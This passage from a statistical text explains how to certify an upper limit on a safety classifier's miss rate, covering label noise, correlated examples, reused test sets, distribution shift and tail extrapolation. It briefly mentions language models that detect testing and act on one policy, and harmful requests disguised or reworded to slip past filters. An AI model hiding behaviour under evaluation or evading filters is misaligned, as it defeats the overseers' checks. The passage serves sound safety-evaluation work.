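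These methods improve estimates, but a certificate needs an upper limit on the miss rate that holds wherever the misses are. Suppose a service has flagged about 300,000 harmful inputs and left 3 billion inputs unflagged. A target miss rate of 0.0001 allows about 30 misses among the 3 billion. To certify this with 95% confidence, the team would need to label about 300 million randomly sampled unflagged inputs and find no harmful ones, so skipping the flagged inputs saves almost no labeling.

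Suppose the team can label 6 million inputs and expects any misses to score just below the threshold. It labels the 3 million highest-scoring unflagged inputs, then a random 3 million of the rest, or about one in a thousand. It finds no harmful inputs in either group. If the labels are right, the group near the threshold has no misses. For the rest, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in a million, or about 3,000 misses, so the team can certify only that the miss rate is at most about 1%. If the team had drawn all 6 million inputs at random, the limit would have been about 1,500 misses, or 0.5%.

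The stratified plan does worse because, without assumptions, the limit has to allow for every miss being in the most thinly sampled group. Misses there are the most likely to go unsampled, and labeling more examples from other groups doesn't change that. When no misses turn up, the best assumption-free plan is to sample every group at the same rate, which is no better than a simple random sample. If reviewers do find a miss in a group sampled at one in a thousand, it represents about a thousand misses.

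Stratified sampling is still a good way to find misses that engineers can learn from. It reduces the number of examples needed for a certificate only if the team assumes that low-scoring inputs are rarely harmful. The data alone cannot justify that assumption, as the two-worlds argument shows.

### Separate certificates for each type of harm

A single certificate for all harmful inputs can hide a high miss rate for a rare type. If a tenth of the harmful inputs concern chemical weapons, a classifier with an overall miss rate of 0.0001 could be missing one in a thousand of the chemical weapons inputs. Certifying each type separately prevents this, but each added certificate could also be false. With ten types of harm and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 40%.

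The usual remedy is to test each type at δ = 0.005. The chance that at least one of the ten certificates is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate risks, so it stays within 5%. If no misses are allowed, each type then needs 52,981 harmful examples to certify a miss rate below 0.0001, or about 530,000 for all ten. If the types were equally common and one input in 10,000 were harmful, collecting that many would mean reviewing about 5.3 billion random inputs.

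The shares can be unequal if the team sets them in advance. For example, it could give 0.03 of the risk to the type with the fewest examples and divide the remaining 0.02 equally among the other nine. The rare type would then need about 35,100 examples and the others about 61,100 each.

A team that will issue only one joint certificate, and only if all ten types pass, does not need to divide the 5% risk among the types. If any type's miss rate exceeds the target, the certificate would be false, but the team can issue it only if that type passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Each type then needs 29,956 examples with no misses. However, if every type has a true miss rate of 0.00001, all ten pass this test only 5% of the time. Allowing three misses in about 77,500 examples per type raises that chance to 92%.

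Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, apply such tests to medical images. Their system uses an image classifier's output to recommend an action, such as routine follow-up or an urgent referral. A serious error is an unsuitable recommendation for a patient with a severe condition, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. Li and Yu calculate the serious error rate among severe cases only, so it works like a miss rate.

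The skin-lesion system had 336 candidate versions. Each needed one test of whether it included the correct diagnosis and three tests of serious errors, one each for all severe cases, melanoma, and squamous-cell carcinoma (a rarer skin cancer). Dividing a 5% risk among the 1,344 tests left about 0.0037% for each.

| Group | Severe cases | Upper limit on serious errors | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
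|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 302 | 4.9% | certified | refused |
| Squamous-cell carcinoma | 42 | 21.6% | refused | refused |

The system made no serious errors on the 42 carcinoma cases, but the test still did not support the claim. Dividing the risk was only part of the reason, because even a single test at 95% confidence would have given a limit of 6.9%, which is above 5%.

Li and Yu also calculated how many severe cases each of their three datasets would need for an overall target of 1%, assuming no errors.

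| Dataset | Severe cases available | Cases needed for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19 and other lung disease) | 366 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 |
| Eye scans for diabetic damage | 65 | 918 |

The chest X-ray figure is the highest because that dataset had the most candidates, 2,394. Choosing one candidate in advance, on separate data, would have lowered the requirement to 459 examples. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates tested, so testing 2,394 candidates instead of one took 2.7 times as many examples. But a shortlist helps only if it includes a good candidate, and the one chosen in advance made four serious errors on the 366 cases, while the one selected from the full set made two.

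A team has to divide its risk in this way when it compares several classifiers on the same harmful examples, but not when it chooses among thresholds for one classifier, because the high-confidence rule already covers every threshold.

When no version passed, Li and Yu still reported the best one with a weaker label. For chest X-rays, the selected version made two errors in 366 cases. The formula for the average guarantee gives (2 + 1)/(366 + 1), or 0.8%, which is below the 1% target. But Li and Yu treat this result as a description and not a certificate, partly because they had picked the version from thousands.

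### Stopping when the count looks good

Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the classifier passes. But the binomial limits assume that n is fixed in advance. Stopping at the first pass gives the classifier repeated chances to pass by luck, because the team responds to an unlucky run by labelling more examples.

Lewis and colleagues show the effect with an example from document review. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant, and reviewers want to find half of them. They have a random sample of ten relevant documents and stop when they have come across five of the ten. At that point they have found 50% of the sample but, on average, only 5/11 (about 45%) of the collection. This stopping rule is widely used.

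The risk of falsely certifying a miss rate grows with every extra chance to pass. A second round after one miss raises it from 5% to 7.6%. If, after every failure, the team adds examples to reach the next sample size in the table of allowed misses, the risk is 10.8% after four checks and 12.8% after six. Without a limit on the number of checks, it can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

The simplest valid alternative is to plan the checks and divide δ among them. A team that wants two checks could give each a risk of 2.5%, which keeps the total risk at or below 5%. It would certify the threshold if the first 36,887 examples contained no misses, or if about 55,700 examples contained at most one.

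A more flexible method treats the test as a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the miss rate is α or higher. For a target of 0.0001, and a bet suited to a true miss rate of 0.00001, the rules are:

- after each catch, multiply the stake by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009
- after each miss, divide the stake by 10
- certify the threshold if the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% risk

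If the true miss rate is α or higher, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. The team can stop at any time, or continue after a disappointing result, without raising this chance above 5%.

With no misses, the stake reaches 20 after about 33,300 examples, 11% more than the fixed test needs. Each miss adds about 25,600 examples. If the true miss rate is 0.00001, the betting test takes about 44,700 examples on average and eventually certifies the classifier every time. The fixed plan with one allowed miss takes 47,400 and fails 8% of the time. For a true miss rate of 0.00005, a bet suited to that rate multiplies the stake by about 1.00005 after a catch and halves it after a miss. It takes about 195,000 examples on average, while the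 fixed plan takes 194,400 and fails 18% of the time. The actual number can be far above the average, so a team with a fixed budget may still run out of examples.

The team may change the size of its bet as it learns, but it must set each bet before scoring the next example. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) extends betting methods to the choice of which inputs to label. The method uses each new input and the earlier data to set the probability of requesting a label. This probability can be high for inputs whose labels are likely to be informative, but it never falls below a fixed minimum, so every kind of input has some chance of being checked. The guarantee holds at every moment as long as the labelling rule and the bet depend only on data already collected. When misses are rare, the method can reduce labelling only to a limited extent, because without assumptions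 the misses may again be among the inputs it labels least often.

### Sharing scarce examples between training and calibration

Training uses up harmful examples too. If a team with 40,000 of them followed the umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues and split them in half, it would have 20,000 for calibration, enough to certify a miss rate of about 0.00015 at 95% confidence. To certify 0.0001, it would have to keep at least 29,956 for calibration, leaving at most 10,044 for training. The classifier might then separate harmful from harmless inputs less well and raise more false alarms.

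The umbrella algorithm can also split the examples at random several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote, so that most examples are used for training in some round. Voting weakens the guarantee, however, because the combined classifier misses a harmful input when at least half of the individual classifiers miss it. If each one's miss rate equals the target, the combined miss rate could be up to twice the target.

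*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split by using every unsafe example for both tasks. A person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The method stores the robot's state at that moment, such as its position, angle and speed, and then warns when the robot comes close to a stored state.

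To set the alarm distance, the method measures how far each of the N unsafe states is from its nearest neighbour among the others. It sorts these N distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target miss rate. With 25 unsafe states and a target miss rate of 20%, this is the 21st distance. The system raises an alarm whenever the robot is within that distance of any stored unsafe state.

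The proof uses the ranks of all 26 states, including a new unsafe one, by distance to their nearest neighbour among the other 25. The states are exchangeable, so the new state's distance is among the 21 smallest with probability at least 21/26, or 81%. The method calculates its threshold without the new state. Adding it could shorten the old states' nearest-neighbour distances but not lengthen them, so the threshold is at least as large as it would be with the new state included. The alarm therefore sounds at least 81% of the time.

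A robot's run consists of many related states, but the guarantee covers whole runs. If a run becomes unsafe without any alarm, there was no alarm at its unsafe state, so the chance of this is also at most the target.

With N unsafe examples, the smallest possible target miss rate is 1/(N + 1), as with the ordinary conformal rule. This is 3.8% for 25 examples, but it would be 9.1% if the team held back ten of them for calibration. Reusing the examples avoids that increase, but a target of 0.0001 still needs 9,999 unsafe examples. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When Feldman and colleagues repeated a simulated example 1,000 times with 30 unsafe points, the share of new unsafe points that the method caught varied between repetitions. It varied less with 60 or 120 points.

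One test of the method used a small drone flying around obstacles that its controller did not know about. The drone crashed in 52% of simulated flights. With 25 unsafe flights and a target of 20%, the warning system sounded before every crash in a test of 50 flights. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test flights each, the average share of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within the guaranteed limit.

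For comparison, they trained standard classifiers on 15 unsafe flights and calibrated them on the other ten. At the same miss rate, the nearest-neighbour method raised about as many false alarms as a random forest that gave extra weight to the rare unsafe cases, and fewer than all the other classifiers. The best version also used safe flights, by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state, which keeps the guarantee. A state close to a past unsafe state then gets a low score unless it is even closer to a safe one.

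In another experiment, the drone flew through a gate using camera images. A person labelled 45 of 200 simulated flights unsafe. The team compressed each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances and used 30 unsafe flights in each of 20 random splits. The average miss rate stayed below the target with every compression method, but the number of false alarms depended heavily on the method. Simple statistical compression worked better than features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

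Reusing the examples is practical here because a nearest-neighbour rule needs no training beyond storing them. For most other classifiers, the same proof would require retraining the classifier N + 1 times for every new input. A text filter could apply the method by using an existing language model to convert each request into a list of numbers, then measuring distances between the lists. The team would have to leave its harmful examples out of that model's training.

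## Faults that void a certificate

The sample sizes so far assume that the team drew independent harmful examples from the same source as future harmful inputs, labelled them correctly and fixed the test before seeing any results. If any of these conditions fails, the formulas still produce an upper limit on the miss rate, but it may be too low, which makes the certificate false, or so high that no useful threshold can pass.

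### Examples that come in families

A tester who writes one harmful prompt and rewords it 24 times has 25 examples, but they are not independent, because a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Templates, machine translation and automatic rewording all produce related examples like these.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results for two members of the same family. If the true miss rate is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.1, a classifier that misses one member of a family has about a 10% chance of missing any other member, rather than 0.01%.

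For families of 25, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A set of 30,000 examples in 1,200 families therefore estimates the miss rate only as precisely as 30,000 / 3.4, or about 8,800, independent examples. A team that ignores the families and certifies a target of 0.0001 after a clean test has a 23% risk of issuing a false certificate instead of 5%.

Putting 8,800 into the binomial formula gives a limit of 0.00034, which is more cautious than it needs to be. The design effect describes how widely the number of misses varies, but the limit after a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no misses at all. A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each family its own miss rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p, and ρ determines how much the families differ. With s = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that a family of m examples contains no misses is

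(1 − sp/s) × (1 − sp/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − sp/(s + m − 1))

For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 1 − 12.3p when p is small, whereas 25 independent examples would give 1 − 25p. A clean test on 1,200 families is therefore equivalent to about 14,800 independent examples, and the limit is 0.00020. Certifying a target of 0.0001 takes about 60,700 examples under this model and about 101,900 with the design effect. The model also handles misses more naturally than the design effect, which divides by 3.4 and so turns one miss into 0.29 of a miss.

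| Correlation ρ within families of 25 | Design effect | Limit after 30,000 clean examples, reduced number in binomial formula | Limit after 30,000 clean examples, beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.00034 | 0.00020 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.0013 | 0.00065 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Both methods need a value for ρ, and the team cannot estimate it from a clean test, which has no misses to compare. The team could estimate ρ at a higher threshold, where misses are more common, but only by assuming that misses cluster to the same degree at the real threshold. Without such an assumption, the safe choice is the last row, which treats each family as a single example. Drawing one example at random from each family gives the same limit. Luo and colleagues did this by taking one trajectory from each traffic scene.

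Families are easiest to find if the team records where each example came from and searches for near-duplicates before the test. The team should also keep each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the calibration set, so that the classifier isn't tested on close copies of its training examples.

Kaur describes an extreme kind of dependence in tests of language models. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single policy throughout, all of its answers depend on that policy, so extra prompts cannot provide more information than the policy contains.

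### Harmless examples labelled harmful

In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) cite estimates that about 5% of the labels in real-world databases are wrong. Even 0.1% is too many for a target miss rate of 0.0001, because 30,000 examples labeled harmful would then include about 30 harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier scores every harmful input above every harmless one, but 30 of the 30,000 examples labeled harmful are actually harmless. The high-confidence rule sets the threshold at the lowest score, which belongs to a harmless example. If the 30 are typical harmless inputs, the lowest of them scores below about 97% of harmless traffic, so the classifier flags nearly everything. If a team instead tests a fixed threshold that separates the two groups perfectly, the 30 harmless examples count as misses, and the upper limit on the miss rate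 is about 0.0014, or 14 times the target.

Label errors of this kind make the certificate too cautious but not false. Yao and colleagues simulated the same bell-curve scores as Tong and colleagues, but 15% of the examples in each labelled class really belonged to the other. They applied the umbrella algorithm with a 5% limit on the serious error, using between 200 and 2,000 noisy examples of the serious class. In 1,000 repetitions at each size, the true rate of the serious error was always far below 5%, and the other error was very common. This happens because a threshold that misses 5% of the noisy serious class misses only 0.6% of the true one, and its false-alarm rate is about 70%. With correct labels, a threshold with a 5% miss rate would have a false-alarm rate of 36%.

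Yao and colleagues correct for this with a label-noise version of the algorithm. It needs two numbers, m₀, the share of "harmful" labels that are right, and m₁, the share of "harmless" labels that conceal a harmful example. Let A be the apparent miss rate among examples labelled harmful, and U the share of examples labelled harmless that the classifier does not flag. Then

A − true miss rate = (1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁) × (U − A)

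Everything on the right except m₀ and m₁ can come from noisy data. The algorithm sets aside some of the labelled examples to estimate this gap. For each candidate threshold, it subtracts the gap from the usual high-confidence limit on the apparent miss rate. It picks the least cautious threshold for which the result meets the target.

Experts must supply m₀ and m₁, and these estimates must understate the noise. In one simulation, even estimates that were right on average failed to control the serious error with high probability, because they overstated the noise about half the time and the algorithm then subtracted too much.

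At a target miss rate of 0.0001, the correction for wrong labels is hard to use. Even if a team knew that exactly 0.1% of its labels were wrong, it would need roughly 300,000 examples to certify a perfect classifier, because the number of wrong labels in a sample varies by chance. Rechecking the "harmful" examples that score lowest takes less work, since there may be only a few dozen. These should be mixed with clearly harmful examples so that reviewers don't know which ones are blocking the certificate, since knowing could tempt them to excuse a real miss.

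### Harmful examples labelled harmless

Labelling harmful examples as harmless can make a certificate false, because those examples never enter the calibration set and the classifier's misses on them aren't counted. If they were a random sample of harmful inputs, the only effect would be a smaller calibration set. The model of Yao and colleagues assumes this, because it treats each noisy class as a mixture of typical examples from the two true classes.

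The harmful examples missing from the calibration set are often the hard ones. Both the reviewer and the classifier may miss a request for a dangerous synthesis that reads like a homework question. Suppose one harmful input in 1,000 is disguised this way, and the reviewers and the classifier miss all of them. The calibration set could then contain 30,000 harmful examples with no misses, and the team would certify a miss rate of 0.0001 when the true rate is 0.001. Collecting more examples with the same reviewers would only push the certified rate further below the true one.

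A simple inequality shows how accurate the labels have to be:

true miss rate ≤ miss rate among harmful inputs that reviewers recognise + share of harmful inputs that reviewers fail to recognise

The test bounds only the first term. To bound the second, the team can plant known harmful examples, including disguised ones, among the inputs it sends for labelling and count how many the reviewers miss. For the sum to stay below 0.0001, the reviewers' miss rate must also be below 0.0001, and showing this takes at least as many planted examples as the classifier's test needs. Planted examples also cover only the disguises the team has thought of. A second group of reviewers with different expertise may find others by checking a random sample of the unflagged inputs.

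### Levels chosen after seeing the data

Some engineers have used conformal prediction to estimate, from test runs, how likely a robot or vehicle is to fail. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that the conformal guarantee cannot be inverted to give this probability, and they demonstrate the problem with a calibration set of two runs.

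Each run is either safe or unsafe, and b is the unknown probability that a run is unsafe. The conformal method uses the two test runs to predict a set of possible outcomes for the next one. In the example, it predicts "safe" if at least one test run was safe. If both were unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right but gives the user no information.

The team fixes a permitted error E in advance. The guarantee is that, with probability at least E² over the two test runs, the prediction will be right for a new run with probability at least 1 − E. Suppose E = 0.9, which gives a confidence of 81%, and b is really 0.95.

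1. Both test runs are unsafe 90.25% of the time. The method predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right.
2. At least one test run is safe the other 9.75% of the time. The method predicts "safe", which is right for only 5% of new runs, less than the required 10%.

The guarantee holds, because 90.25% is more than 81%. It holds only because the method usually makes the useless prediction.

Now suppose that one test run was safe and the other unsafe, so the method predicts "safe". This does not justify 81% confidence that at most 90% of runs are unsafe. The 81% is how often the whole procedure makes an adequate prediction, including the useless ones, and is not the probability that the unknown b is at most 0.9. Here b is 0.95, so the claim would be false every time the method predicted "safe".

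This objection does not affect the high-confidence rule for setting a threshold, which counts "flag everything" as a refusal. In the two-run example, a team could decide in advance to claim "at most 90% of runs are unsafe" only when the method predicts "safe". It would make a false claim in 9.75% of draws, within the permitted 19%. This procedure is the binomial test with one failure allowed in two runs. Coppola and Mazo reject an earlier paper's claim that the conformal method reduces to the Clopper–Pearson interval for yes-or-no data. The two methods agree on whether to accept a limit fixed beforehand, but the conformal guarantee alone does not produce a limit that adapts to the number of failures.

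Coppola and Mazo also stress that a team must fix the levels before it sees the calibration data. They criticise a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal on verifying learned controllers because it lets a level depend on the data. They recommend established binomial methods such as Clopper–Pearson.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, make the same mistake. They cite Lin and Bansal but not Coppola and Mazo. Their filter watches a simulated car as it overtakes on a highway and replaces the ordinary controller when a learned safety estimate gets too low. To certify the combined system, they run N fresh simulations and count the k runs that end in a failure. Their proof then sets the conformal error level to

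α = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

and concludes that the probability of a safe run is at least (N − k)/(N + 1). Since k is the observed number of failures, α depends on the data, and the average guarantee no longer applies.

The error can be large. In one experiment, the car crashed or left the road in 2 of 50 runs. The formula gives a failure rate of at most 3/51, or 5.9%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 12.1%. A controller with a true failure rate of 10% would fail four or fewer times in 43% of 50-run tests, and the formula would then put its failure rate below 10%.

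Tabbara and colleagues also state that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. This distribution describes how the results of a rule with a fixed rank vary between calibration sets. It describes a fixed system's unknown safety after one test only if the team also adopts a Bayesian prior. Its 5th percentile still equals the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on safety at 95% confidence, so a team could keep that one number and justify it with the binomial argument.

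### Reused test sets

A test set stops being a fair test once engineers use its results to change the classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 3 of 30,000 harmful examples, which gives an upper limit of 0.00026 on its miss rate. The engineers add the three missed prompts to the training data, retrain, and test again on the same 30,000 examples. The new version catches them all, and the upper limit falls to 0.0001. If the retrained classifier has only memorised the three prompts, its miss rate on new inputs has not changed.

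Lowering the threshold to the lowest calibration score is safe because the high-confidence rule accounts for it. Retraining can void the certificate because it changes the scores, and it can change them most for the examples in the test. Public test sets have a similar weakness, since developers may have unknowingly trained on them.

The cleanest remedy is to keep a separate set for the final test and use it once. A team that expects failures can instead plan several rounds on one set, if the engineers learn only that a version failed, not which examples it missed. The versions they would submit after each failure then don't depend on the details of the test set, so the guarantee holds if the team divides δ among the rounds. Three rounds at a total risk of 5%, with no misses allowed, need about 40,900 examples.

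### Certificates that are rarely issued

Even a correct procedure can issue mostly false certificates if it rarely issues any, because δ limits false certificates as a share of all attempts, not of certificates issued.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured both shares in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to control a robot from recorded runs. Their method selects the recordings it scores as safest, and a second program learns to imitate them. The certificate states that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe, with δ = 10%. To issue it, the method labels 200 random recordings and tests a series of thresholds, starting with the strictest. If the strictest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate.

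Haroon and Fleming repeated the calibration 2,000 times for each combination of task, training run and sample size. The method issued a false certificate in at most 7.8% of attempts for every combination, so the guarantee held. The result is different when counting only the attempts that issued a certificate.

| Task | Attempts that ended in a certificate | Certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|
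| CarRun | nearly 100% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

For Ant and PointGoal2, even the strictest selection contains too many unsafe recordings. The method correctly issues no certificate in nearly every attempt, and the few certificates it does issue come from unusually lucky samples. A low certification rate does not always mean that the certificates are false. On a task called Swimmer, the method issued a certificate in 10% of attempts, and only 3% of those certificates were false.

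The two shares are linked by a simple bound:

P(false, given a certificate) ≤ δ / P(certificate)

For PointGoal1 the bound is 15%, and for PointGoal2 it is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A user with a single calibration sample doesn't know P(certificate), but Haroon and Fleming estimate it from the same 200 labels. The resulting bound held in all 24 combinations of task and training run where the method certified in at least a tenth of attempts. It failed in 15 of the other 16, where the estimate of P(certificate) was several times too high. The bound is therefore least reliable when the method rarely certifies, which is when the user most needs a warning.

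The same problem affects tests of classifiers. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 classifiers on separate sets of 29,956 harmful examples, allowing no misses. One classifier has a miss rate of 0.00001, and the other 99 are just above the target of 0.0001. On average, about five of the 99 pass, and the good one passes 74% of the time, so about 87% of the certificates are false. If 50 of the classifiers were good, about 6% of the certificates would be false. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts failed to judge a certificate. A smaller δ also helps, though it takes more examples.

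### When the new cases come from somewhere else

All the guarantees so far require new harmful inputs to resemble the calibration examples. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured what happens when new inputs differ from the calibration examples. They studied systems that detect faulty machines by sound or identify AI-generated images, and decline to answer when unsure. The certificate limits the error rate among the inputs the system answers, with δ = 10%. This error rate differs from a miss rate, but the certificate depends on the same assumption.

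In one experiment they simulated six groups of inputs that differed in difficulty and in how common errors were. They set the threshold with the Clopper–Pearson limit, corrected for the number of thresholds tried. In some trials they divided the data at random, so the calibration and test sets both contained all six groups. In others they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table shows how often, in 100 trials, the error rate exceeded the permitted rate.

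| Permitted error rate | Random division | New groups in the test | New groups, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The same rule on the same data stayed well within the permitted 10% when the data were divided at random, but exceeded it when the groups were new. A failure on the random division would suggest a mistake in the code or the method, while a failure only on new groups suggests that the inputs changed.

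Results on real data were mixed. For AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang calibrated on four image generators and tested on three others. The error rate exceeded the permitted 20% in 6% of trials, which is within δ. For machine sounds, where the permitted error rate was 40%, three of the four scoring methods exceeded that limit in 18% to 26% of trials.

A few difficult groups caused the failures. In the image experiment, the rule never failed with at most one of the three hardest generators in the test set, failed 21% of the time with two, and always failed with all three. For machine sounds, almost all the failures came from valves. The rule failed in 63% of the trials that had valves in the test set and in none of the others. As with rare types of harm, a single limit for the whole mixture does not reveal the difficult groups.

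Zhou and Wang tried setting a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. As the last column of the table shows, this brought the failures back within δ. But at a permitted error rate of 10%, the share of inputs the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%. The method also has no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration set.

Using a safety system can change the inputs it receives. Tabbara and colleagues found that a more cautious filter did not reliably reduce crashes. They suggest this was partly due to chance in their 50 trials and partly because the filter intervened earlier, which put its backup controller in situations missing from the training data. They therefore ran a new test of the combined system. With a chatbot filter, users may change the inputs deliberately by rewording blocked requests until one gets through.

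An upper limit on the miss rate for one source of harmful examples does not apply to another source without an assumption that links the two. If 0.1% of new harmful requests use a trick that is absent from the calibration source, and the classifier misses all of those requests, its miss rate on new harmful requests is at least 0.1%, however many examples the team tested.

One possible link is the assumption that no kind of harmful input is more than, say, five times as common among new cases as in the calibration source. The miss rate on new cases is then at most five times the miss rate on the source. A team that accepts this assumption can certify a target of 0.0001 by showing that the miss rate on its source is at most 0.00002, which takes about 149,800 examples with no misses. The assumption fails if new cases include a trick that the calibration source does not contain, because five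 times a frequency of zero is still zero.

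## What to do when the examples are too few

The two-worlds argument shows that a team with too few harmful examples has only three options. It can claim a higher miss rate, flag more inputs, or add an assumption in place of the missing data.

### Claiming what the data support

The first two options need no new assumption. If a classifier catches all 300 harmful test examples, the team can certify a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. A weak certificate is still useful because the operator can use it to estimate how much the other safeguards have to handle. A service that expects 5,000 harmful requests a year and holds a 1% certificate should plan for up to about 50 misses a year.

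The team can still reach a miss rate of 0.0001 if it is willing to flag many more inputs. It keeps the certified threshold and also flags a random share of the inputs that score below it. A harmful input is then missed only if it scores below the threshold and is not randomly flagged, so the miss rate is the product of those two probabilities.

| Harmful examples, all caught | Certified miss rate, 95% confidence | Share of the remaining inputs to flag at random for a target of 0.0001 |
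|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 15,000 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 0.00012 | 17% |

A filter that blocks 17% of ordinary traffic at random is hard to justify, and, as with random tie-breaking, users can get past it by resending their requests. Sending the randomly flagged inputs to a human reviewer instead of blocking them inconveniences users less, but any harmful input the reviewer releases counts as a miss again.

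### Extrapolating from the lowest scores

The conformal rule uses only the order of the harmful scores. A tail model also uses their values, estimating from the lowest observed scores how low the unseen ones go. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record.

1. Choose a cut-off score u that a small share of the harmful examples fall below, say 5%.
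2. For each of those examples, record how far its score is below u.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these distances. It has a scale σ, which sets the typical distance, and a shape ξ, which sets how quickly large distances become rare.
4. Find the distance x that only a share α of all harmful inputs exceed, and put the threshold at u − x.

Under the fitted model, the miss rate at a threshold of u − x is

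0.05 × (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is 0, the second factor becomes exp(−x/σ). To get from 0.05 to 0.0001, the second factor has to equal 1/500, so x/σ = (500^ξ − 1)/ξ, or ln 500 when ξ is 0. The table gives x/σ for three values of ξ, and the resulting threshold for a classifier with u = 0.60 and σ = 0.04.

| Shape ξ | Distance below u, in units of σ | Threshold for a miss rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
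| −0.2 | 3.6 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.11 |

With a negative shape, the scores have a floor, which here is five scale units below u, at 0.40. With a positive shape, very low scores remain fairly common. The three thresholds would produce very different numbers of false alarms, and a small sample isn't enough to tell the shapes apart. If 2,000 harmful examples put 100 scores in the tail, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1 when the true shape is near zero, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. If the true shape were 0.2, a team that assumed 0 and set the threshold at 0.35 would have a true miss rate of about 0.0009, and a team that assumed −0.2 would have a rate of 0.0034, 34 times the target.

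The theory gives a reason to use this family of curves. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that the tails of most well-known distributions approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the cut-off moves towards the extreme. This result holds in the limit, so a team can't use it to tell whether its own 5% cut-off is far enough out. A more extreme cut-off makes the curve fit better but leaves fewer scores to fit it to. Engelke and colleagues also say that any guarantee beyond the data needs additional assumptions.

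Extrapolating a classifier's miss rate from a fitted curve assumes that unseen harmful inputs belong to the same smooth tail as the low-scoring ones in the sample. This assumption fails if one harmful input in 1,000 is written in a cipher and scores near zero. A sample of 2,000 harmful inputs would contain no such input about 13.5% of the time, and the fitted curve would then show no sign of the problem.

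A team can partly check the extrapolation by refitting the model with cut-offs at 3%, 5% and 10% and seeing whether the threshold moves much. It can also take a type of harm for which it has 50,000 examples, fit the model to 1,000 of them, and compare the predicted threshold with the one that the full set supports. If the two thresholds are close, extrapolation works for that type of harm, which is some reason to trust it for a similar one.

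#### Tests of tail models

The best estimate of a tail threshold is often too high, because the fit has errors of its own. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, therefore use the cautious end of a confidence interval. Their work concerns forecasts, where the danger is a value above the predicted range, but the method carries over to low harmful scores. For a target of 0.0001, the team would

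1. estimate the score that only 0.00005 of harmful inputs fall below,
2. calculate a confidence interval that contains this score with probability 99.995%, and
3. put the threshold at the lower end of the interval.

A new harmful input can be missed only if it scores below the true value in step 1 or if the interval fails to contain that value. Each has a probability of at most 0.00005, so the average guarantee holds at 0.0001. A team that wants the high-confidence guarantee could instead use a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the score that 0.0001 of harmful inputs fall below. Both guarantees require the interval or limit to have its stated coverage, which depends on the tail model.

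Pasche and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000, 3,163 or 10,000 calibration points and target error rates from 0.001 down to 0.00001. The ordinary conformal rule gave infinitely wide ranges in most settings, which is equivalent to flagging everything. Ranges based on the best estimate of the tail had error rates above the target when the calibration set was small and the target strict. The cautious version met the target on average in every setting except one, falling slightly short with a target of 0.00001, 10,000 points and forecasts from a neural network.

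With only 1,000 points and the strictest target, the software failed to find the end of the interval in up to 85% of runs. It had to use 50 tail values to estimate something more than a hundred times rarer than the data could show. Pasche and colleagues suggest changing the cut-off slightly or switching to another type of interval when this happens.

These simulations used a normal distribution and Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails. Both have smooth tails, which suit the model, so they provide little evidence about hidden groups like the cipher requests.

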